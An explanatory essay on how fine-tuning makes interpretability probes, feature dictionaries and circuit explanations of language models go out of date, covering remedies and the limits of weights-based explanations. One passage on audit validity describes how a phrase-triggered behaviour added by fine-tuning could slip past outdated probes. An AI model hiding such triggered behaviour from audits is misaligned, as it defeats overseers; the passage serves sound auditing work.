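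Gupte and colleagues calculate the cost of an outdated dictionary for a simplified, linear version that keeps only a few directions of the activity. The cost is

*S* = tr[(*P*ₜ − *P*₀)Σₜ],

where *P*₀ projects activity onto the directions that the old dictionary keeps, *P*ₜ onto those that a refitted one would keep, and Σₜ is the covariance of the new activity. The trace, tr, adds up the variance that the old dictionary misses but a refitted one would capture. Suppose activity has a variance of 9 along one direction and 1 along another, and the dictionary keeps only the larger. Its squared error is 1. If the larger direction turns by 30°, the old dictionary's error rises to 1 + 8 sin² 30° = 3, while a refitted one still has an error of 1.

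Refitting restored most of the reconstruction in both models, but not the full usefulness of single features. In Pythia, probes limited to the one, two or five best features still did worse than in the control, although probes that used the whole dictionary did about as well as in the control. The calculation suggests why this can happen. If a concept that gave one feature a value of 4 now lies halfway between two features, it gives each about 2.8. The two together still carry the concept, but neither is as good an indicator by itself. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind after refitting, and Gupte and colleagues trained only one series of models per condition, so it isn't clear how general the effect is.

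### When tools carry over

Dictionaries sometimes still work after fine-tuning. Gupte and colleagues cite a 2024 post by Connor Kissane and others as evidence that dictionaries carry over from base models to chat models, which are fine-tuned for conversation. Chopra cites the same post as evidence that reconstruction is fragile after fine-tuning. Both readings could be right if the outcome depends on the models and their training.

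Whether probes and dictionaries still work after an update seems to depend most on the update's purpose. Quantization is meant to keep a model's outputs the same, and Duan found that it also mostly preserved the activity that probes use. Gupte and colleagues report from earlier work that dictionaries can also stay accurate after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. There is no comparable reason to expect fine-tuning to preserve a model's old activations.

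Depth seems to matter for dictionaries, since Chopra found the most change in late layers, as did Gupte and colleagues. Probes don't always follow this pattern. In Duan's tests, LoRA training harmed probes at most depths, and QLoRA harmed them most around the middle layers.

The amount of training surely matters too, but we can't calculate a rate of decay per step or per example from these studies, because they differ in model, learning rate, data and measure. None of them shows how many examples a given probe can withstand. But the fall of 8.1 points after 256 examples shows that a short fine-tuning run isn't automatically safe.

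### Refitting, aligning and constraining

Refitting a probe is the most direct remedy, but it requires labelled examples of whatever the probe should detect. Refitting a dictionary requires only activations from the new model and more training. However, the results for Pythia show that good reconstruction doesn't establish that the old descriptions of the features still apply, so the descriptions have to be checked again.

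Alignment needs unlabelled text, the new checkpoint, and either the old checkpoint or its stored activations. One map per layer can serve every probe at that layer. Duan tested alignment in 216 cases, and it repaired the probes in all 111 that needed it. The criterion was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70, but typical results were much better than this required. For personal information, the AUC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random rotations and mismatched pairs of texts made the probes worse, so the maps captured a real correspondence between the checkpoints.

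Anchored probes avoid fitting a map after each update. Each probe takes as input the similarity between the model's activations for a given text and its activations for a fixed set of reference texts. Rotating all the activations together leaves these similarities unchanged. In *Relative Representations*, the best version of the method lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on Qwen2.5-7B across the updates, but another version, with local anchors, did worse than ordinary probes on that model. The method also requires the developer to run the reference texts through every new version of the model.

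Researchers can also constrain the fine-tuning so that the old tool still fits. Morelli and colleagues compared two penalties. One grows with the squared distance between each image's old and new activations. The other uses the old dictionary to penalise both changes it can't express and features that were inactive before.

| Fine-tuning of CLIP | Unexplained variance | Features kept | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on altered or unusual images |
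|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 100% | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary | 1.28 | 19% | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Distance penalty | 0.23 | 67% | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| Dictionary penalty | 0.25 | 78% | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Both penalties improved accuracy here, but CLIP already represented ordinary photographs well, so fine-tuning may not have needed to change much. On photographs from wildlife cameras, where the original model did very poorly, the distance penalty slightly lowered performance at new locations compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while the dictionary penalty raised it. The main drawback is that each training step also requires the original model's activations, and the dictionary penalty requires a trained dictionary.

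In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) used a similar constraint while training Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B on a series of tasks. They kept the dictionary fixed and measured the average change *d*ᵢ in each feature. They tried to keep *d*ᵢ below a limit for features that should be preserved and above a minimum for features the current task uses. The minimum stops the model from satisfying the constraint by learning nothing. Their main aim was to prevent forgetting, so the results don't directly show how well other tools would work after further training.

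The version that stores no old examples uses 197 kilobytes per task, compared with 6.5 gigabytes for elastic weight consolidation, which Si and Qin also tested. Another version stores 200 text sequences per earlier task. Ning and colleagues also found that protecting weights for one task restricted the features of other tasks almost as much as the features it was meant to protect. This may partly explain why that method made later tasks hard to learn.

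Dingeto's additional predictors constrain training more narrowly. Keeping 64 words readable in Pythia-160M raised the prediction error by 0.010 nats, which could be due to chance, but keeping 512 words readable raised it by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. Using the predictors at only every tenth fine-tuning step still left a fresh probe 89% accurate. The predictors didn't protect words outside the chosen set. Changing the activity at that layer barely affected the model's behaviour, so a probe can remain accurate even when it reads information that the model hardly uses.

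### How long an audit stays valid

An audit that relies on probes or features supports conclusions about the checkpoint the auditors examined. Those conclusions probably also hold for a quantized copy, although Duan recommends spot checks because a few probes got noticeably worse. After any fine-tuning, even with LoRA, the auditors need to test the probes or features again.

Auditors could start by testing the probes most likely to fail. Duan trained predictors to estimate the drop in a probe's AUC from facts known before the update, such as the probe's original accuracy and the type of update. For a type of update left out of the training data, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real drops, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model left out of the training data, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, so an auditor with a new model would gain little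 over the table. Duan recommends using the predictions only to decide what to test first.

A test of a reused probe has to include known positive examples, because an outdated probe still returns a score for every text. If most of those scores are low, the output looks just like that of a working probe on a harmless model. For the same reason, a long period without alarms after an update is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

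Passing a test shows only that a tool still finds what it was designed to find. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to behave differently whenever a certain phrase appears. The old dictionary has no feature for that phrase, and an alignment map may discard the new activity or express it through old features, because it is built to make the new model's activations resemble the old ones. All the old probes could pass their tests while the new behaviour went unnoticed. To look for it, auditors would have to fit a new dictionary to the updated model, or a crosscoder to both versions, and compare the models' behaviour directly.

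## Whether drift undermines explanations of circuits by their weights

An auditor whose probe has gone out of date can refit it. It is harder to say what has gone wrong when a published explanation of a circuit goes out of date, because a weights-based account combines four claims, and drift affects each of them differently:

- The network's present weights, together with its input, determine what it computes.
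- A circuit is the same circuit only while the same units and weights carry it.
- If two networks behave in the same way, they use the same circuit.
- A description of a circuit made at one time will still be correct later.

In their work on two-layer linear networks, Braun, Grant and Saxe argue that an isolated change in synapses or representations may not be enough to infer what a network does or has learned, because many configurations compute the same function. This comes close to an argument against explaining circuits by their weights, but they focus on interpreting neural data and don't discuss the circuits of language models. Applying the argument to those circuits is an inference from their result together with the animal recordings and the checkpoint studies.

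### What the present weights determine

The claim about present weights is true of an artificial network by construction. Anyone who has the architecture, the weights and the input can calculate every activation, apart from any randomness the designers added on purpose. Drift can't count against the claim, because each checkpoint's weights fully account for the activity at that checkpoint. If a head changes its role between two checkpoints, its weights or those of earlier layers have changed too.

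"Weights" has to include biases here. A bias is a number added to a unit's input that acts as a threshold. Interpretability researchers usually count biases among a network's parameters, but a neuron's threshold is physically separate from its synapses. A list of synaptic strengths, which omits thresholds, may not be enough to predict which neurons respond, as the simulations by Haimerl and Machens showed.

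We could repair the claim for brains by adding to the list each neuron's excitability and anything else that affects how it fires. But the claim would then be that a brain's present physical state determines its activity, which hardly anyone denies. We would have given up the more interesting idea that the connections alone are enough.

### Whether it is still the same circuit

The claim that a circuit lasts only as long as its units and weights is partly a definition, so no experiment can refute it, but we can still ask whether it is useful. Taken literally, it implies that any training step that alters a relevant weight produces a new circuit. So would reordering the units in a layer, even though that changes only their labels. A sensible version must at least treat a circuit as the same after its units are reordered or rescaled.

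Gradual replacement is harder to handle. When a spare unit slowly takes over from another, the output can stay the same throughout, and there is no step at which one circuit obviously ends and another begins. This difficulty arises in Pythia-1B, where L13 H7 gradually replaced L15 H7 as the main head for subject-verb agreement. Describing this as two circuits that overlapped for a long time would obscure how much they had in common, including many of the same neurons.

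The strict definition is still useful for some purposes, such as editing or removing a behaviour, which requires knowing which weights produce it now. Knowing that other weights once produced it doesn't help. So drift makes this a poor general definition of a circuit, but doesn't show that it is false.

The same behaviour does not imply the same circuit, and researchers knew this before they recorded drift in language models. Every solution manifold with more than one point is a counterexample. Braun, Grant and Saxe also give a nonlinear one. They trained a network with 1,024 ReLU hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. The experiment shows how little a network's answers restrict its hidden activity, although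 matching classes is less strict than matching outputs, and nobody expects ordinary training to produce such a picture.

With drift, a single network can also change how it implements a task while still performing it. A good score on a behavioural test is therefore weak evidence that an old description of the circuit still applies.

A weaker claim, that networks trained in similar ways tend to develop similar circuits, may still be true. The universal neurons in GPT-2 give it some support. But the ten Pythia-410M runs differed in whether their leading agreement head changed during training, so researchers would have to show this tendency separately for each behaviour.

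### How long a description stays correct

Whether a description still holds later depends on the network and the interval. If an artificial network is never trained again, the description holds indefinitely. Nearly all the zebra finch's song neurons stayed stable for as long as researchers followed them, whereas tuning in mouse parietal cortex mostly changed within weeks. Results differ even among language models. Most of OpenCoder's carriers were replaced, but the few neurons that mattered most for agreement in Pythia-1B mostly stayed.

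Drift is therefore a good reason to give a date or checkpoint with every description of a circuit, but not a reason to expect all descriptions to fail, or to fail at the same speed.

We could also try to save the claim by adding a rule for how the weights change. In principle, an artificial network's present weights, optimiser state, future training data and the order of the examples determine its later weights. But to use this rule, we would have to carry out the training and then analyse the resulting circuit from scratch. If synapses in a brain change partly at random, a similar rule would give only probabilities for the later weights.

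### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

People who want to explain networks by their weights can reply that drift is mainly a problem for units. Neurons and heads are parts of the architecture, and a mechanism can be spread over many of them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore look for mechanisms in the weights as a whole. (Their first author is Dan Braun, whereas Lukas Braun led the work on linear networks.)

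Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all the weights as one long list θ and looks for components of the same length that add up to it:

θ = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*_C.

Each component is a candidate mechanism. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights spread across several layers. One component could contain all of these weights. Removing that component should change the network's output on inputs that require the fact and no others.

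Many sets of components add up to θ, so the method also favours sets in which few components are needed for any one input and each component is simple. "Simple" means that the component's matrices have low rank. A matrix of rank one, for instance, responds to its input along a single direction and writes its result along a single direction. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run the network on a batch of inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each component influences the output.
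2. Run the network again with only the most influential components as its weights.
3. Adjust the components to bring the second output closer to the first, while keeping their total close to θ and their ranks low.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network passed 40 features through 10 hidden units. The directions APD found had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the true ones, though their lengths averaged about 94% of the true lengths. Another network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and APD largely separated the functions even though they shared neurons. But the method needed a lot of computation and tuning, so they considered it suitable only for toy models.

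*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a successor that needs less compute. The method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, and learns a function that predicts how important each piece is for a given input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) developed this approach further in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

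They added a stricter test, that for any input it should be possible to remove the unimportant pieces in any combination, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. Without this requirement, a decomposition could have a separate component for every training example, each producing the right output for that example alone. It would be a lookup table and wouldn't explain how the network works. The requirement also allows explanations to be combined. If one group of pieces is enough to explain one input and another group is enough to explain a second input, the two groups together should still give the right output for both.

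About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token. But the decomposition is far from exact. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the important pieces, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A long enough search also found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed the output drastically.

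The two-unit linear network that adds *x*₁ and *x*₂ shows how drift would affect such a decomposition. Suppose usually only one input is active, so it makes sense to separate the weights that handle *x*₁ from those that handle *x*₂. At first, the component for *x*₁ consists of the weight from *x*₁ to unit 1 and the weight from unit 1 to the output. After the quarter turn, it consists of the weight from *x*₁ to unit 2 and the weight from unit 2 to the output. Removing each network's own component for *x*₁ leaves an output of *x*₂. But subtracting the original component from the turned network's weights gives an output of 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂.

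The same holds for any invertible change *A* in a two-layer linear network. A piece *uv*ᵀ of the first layer becomes (*Au*)*v*ᵀ, and a piece of the second layer becomes *u*(*v*ᵀ*A*⁻¹). Whichever pieces we remove, *A* and *A*⁻¹ still cancel, so every ablation has the same effect, and no piece gains rank. A component can therefore keep its role when the network moves along the solution manifold, even though its weights change.

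This calculation shows that a corresponding decomposition exists, but not that APD would find it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues say they want APD to ignore any weight change that leaves the underlying algorithm the same, but it doesn't yet ignore changes that mix layers. A mechanism spread over two layers can have a higher total rank than the same mechanism in one. This could matter in a case like Pythia-1B, where heads in two layers shared the work for much of training.

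To follow components through training, we would also need to know how much two decompositions of the same weights differ. Bushnaq and colleagues compared decompositions of different sizes. Only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in a decomposition with eight times the capacity. For transcoders, which imitate a layer using a learned dictionary of features, 57% did for a similar difference in size. They interpret this as evidence that their method rarely splits one mechanism into several. But they also report low similarity between the decompositions of different sizes, so many pieces may have had no match. That would make it hard to tell a change in the network from a change in the decomposition.

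Bushnaq and colleagues suggest expressing each training update as a combination of changes to existing components and the creation of new ones. They also suggest decomposing the change fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Either approach could test whether components outlast the units that carry them, but both are still proposals. The researchers' main results come from one model that had already been trained.

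There may also be no single correct decomposition to track. Lee Sharkey, who worked on both papers, told Filan in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that he had not decided whether a network has a true decomposition or only descriptions of different lengths. He said that even for a network he had designed himself, someone else could offer an equivalent description, and he might prefer his own only because it was shorter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems. If the best explanation is just the shortest one, changing the weights could change which explanation is best without changing what the network computes.

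### Training networks with few weights

Another response is to train networks whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code, setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after each update. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still perform the task when they fixed everything else at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same general performance. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

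One task is to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening mark and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Gao and colleagues used a circuit for closing lists to predict how a model would fail. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that extra text should dilute the average, and the model did fail on longer lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A good weights-based account should predict errors like this one, on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

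Sparsity probably also limits drift. If we rotate the hidden activity of the two-unit network by 45° instead of 90°, all four first-layer weights become nonzero, up from two. A network with a fixed number of nonzero weights usually can't make such a change. Ordinary transformers have more freedom to make such rotations, because their layers pass information through a shared list of numbers that they read and write with weighted sums.

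Replacement is still possible in a sparse model. The optimiser keeps calculating updates for the weights that are zero, so a different set of weights could be the largest after the next step. A circuit might then move in jumps instead of drifting smoothly. The pruning tests examine a trained model as it is, so they don't show whether this happens. To find out, researchers could train a sparse model further after its performance has settled, then search for the same circuits again.

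Gao and colleagues note that sparse models are very inefficient and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. To explain an existing model, they train a sparse model and maps that translate between the two models' activations. If someone trained the existing model further, those maps would presumably go out of date, as probes do.

### Telling useful weights from interference

Even in a network that never changes, it can be hard to tell which weights matter. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 Anthropic study published in Transformer Circuits Thread, examines this problem in a one-layer transformer. The model has 4,096 possible tokens but represents each with only 256 numbers, so it can't set the connection between every pair of tokens independently, and some connections are side effects of others. In the study, an interference weight is a connection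 that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

These connections are virtual weights, which combine all the matrices along a path. For example, let *e* be the list of 256 numbers that represents the input token "IN", and let *u* be the list that the model uses to score a possible next token. The virtual weight between the two tokens is *u*ᵀ*e*. The largest virtual weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so it can only make the predictions worse. It rarely matters, because other parts of the model override its effect.

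The study measures a virtual weight's effectiveness by how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness by how much the loss rises without it. A virtual weight's size predicted neither well. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. So although a model's weights determine what it computes, someone who looks only at the largest ones could describe connections that hardly matter.

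Virtual weights can stay the same when the original weights change, an advantage the study wasn't designed to test. If training multiplied the shared list of 256 numbers by an invertible matrix *A* and the later weights compensated, *e* would become *Ae* and *u*ᵀ would become *u*ᵀ*A*⁻¹. Their product, the virtual weight, would be the same even if every original weight had changed. This is exact here because the model lacks the normalisation step that rescales the list between layers in most transformers.

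Researchers could compare virtual weights between tokens at two checkpoints directly, since the tokens stay the same. Other virtual weights connect to learned features, which researchers would first have to match across the checkpoints. I expect ineffective virtual weights to change more than effective ones during long training, because changing them barely affects the model's performance. They couldn't all vary independently, though, since about 331 million virtual weights derive from only 2.9 million parameters.

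The resulting description is also not compact, since the model had more helpful virtual weights than original parameters even after strict filtering. The researchers suspect that a better set of features would give a sparser description.

### Explaining something other than units and weights

If units and weights are too unstable, we could try to explain a behaviour by something that changes less.

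One candidate for what stays stable during drift is the algorithm. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia, the steps for identifying the indirect object stayed the same even as different attention heads came to carry them out. The main objection is that a vague enough description of an algorithm will stay true through almost any change. "Find the subject and match the verb to it" describes every network that makes verbs agree, so it doesn't explain how a particular network does it.

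A useful description of the algorithm therefore has to be specific enough to be proven wrong. It should predict intermediate results, the effects of ablations, or errors on unusual inputs, as Gao and colleagues' account of the list circuit did. These predictions have to be tested on particular units and weights, so even if the algorithm persists as the weights drift, researchers still need a current account of the weights to show that the network uses it.

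Population geometry, meaning the similarities between activity patterns, is another candidate. In the recordings by Deitch and colleagues and by Peters and colleagues, it was much more stable than single neurons. The main objection is that either geometry or function can change without the other. The digit network gave the same answers after its hidden activity was made to look like elephants. And if the readout weights in the four-neuron example changed sign, the mouse would turn the wrong way on every run, even though the similarities between activity patterns would not change.

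Braun, Grant and Saxe show that comparisons of activity can be misleading. They used linear regression to predict one linear network's hidden activity from another's. How well this worked depended mainly on which class of solutions each network belonged to, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. Geometry is probably something an explanation should account for, rather than the explanation itself.

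We could also say that a network works as it does because its weights belong to a class of equivalent settings. By definition, drift within that class would not affect the explanation. But the class is hard to choose. If it includes every setting that produces the same behaviour, it could include both a network that memorised its answers and one that learned a rule, and the explanation would add nothing to a description of the behaviour. A class that allows only reordering and rescaling would leave out most of the drift that researchers have observed.

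Settings with the same output can still differ in ways that matter. Braun, Grant and Saxe changed their digit network in several ways that preserved its output exactly, such as adding idle units, duplicating units or rescaling units' weights. When they added noise to the weights, the altered networks generally made more errors than the original, though duplication did less harm than the other two changes. An ablation can also have an effect in one setting and none in another. So the class of settings has to depend on what we want to explain.

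A compromise based on parameter decomposition would treat two weight settings as equivalent if their components had the same roles. The circuit would then count as the same after the quarter turn, but not after a change from memorising to applying a rule. This depends on finding the components reliably, which is still the method's weak point.

### Where brains and models differ

A brain's synapses keep changing while it is in use, whereas the weights of most released models stay fixed until developers update them, and developers can record exactly when and how they do so. It can therefore be clear how long a weights-based explanation of a released model stays valid. For a brain, this is uncertain, and the experience of being tested may itself change the animal's circuit.

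Researchers can also read every weight and activation in a model they have access to. In mice, they usually record only a small fraction of the relevant neurons, rarely know how these are connected, and may be unable to tell why one of them changed its role. In a model, anyone with the checkpoints from before and after such a change can work out why it happened.

The largest difference between networks and brains is that networks can be copied. Researchers can make a thousand copies of a checkpoint, ablate something different in each and give them all the same input. They can also combine two moments of training, as Dahiya and Blondin did with a head from Pythia-160M. If a head from late in training works in an earlier version of the model, its weights carry out the same function in both. Nobody can put a synapse from day 30 back into the same mouse on day 1, so experimenters must infer from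 separate measurements whether the old circuit would still have worked.
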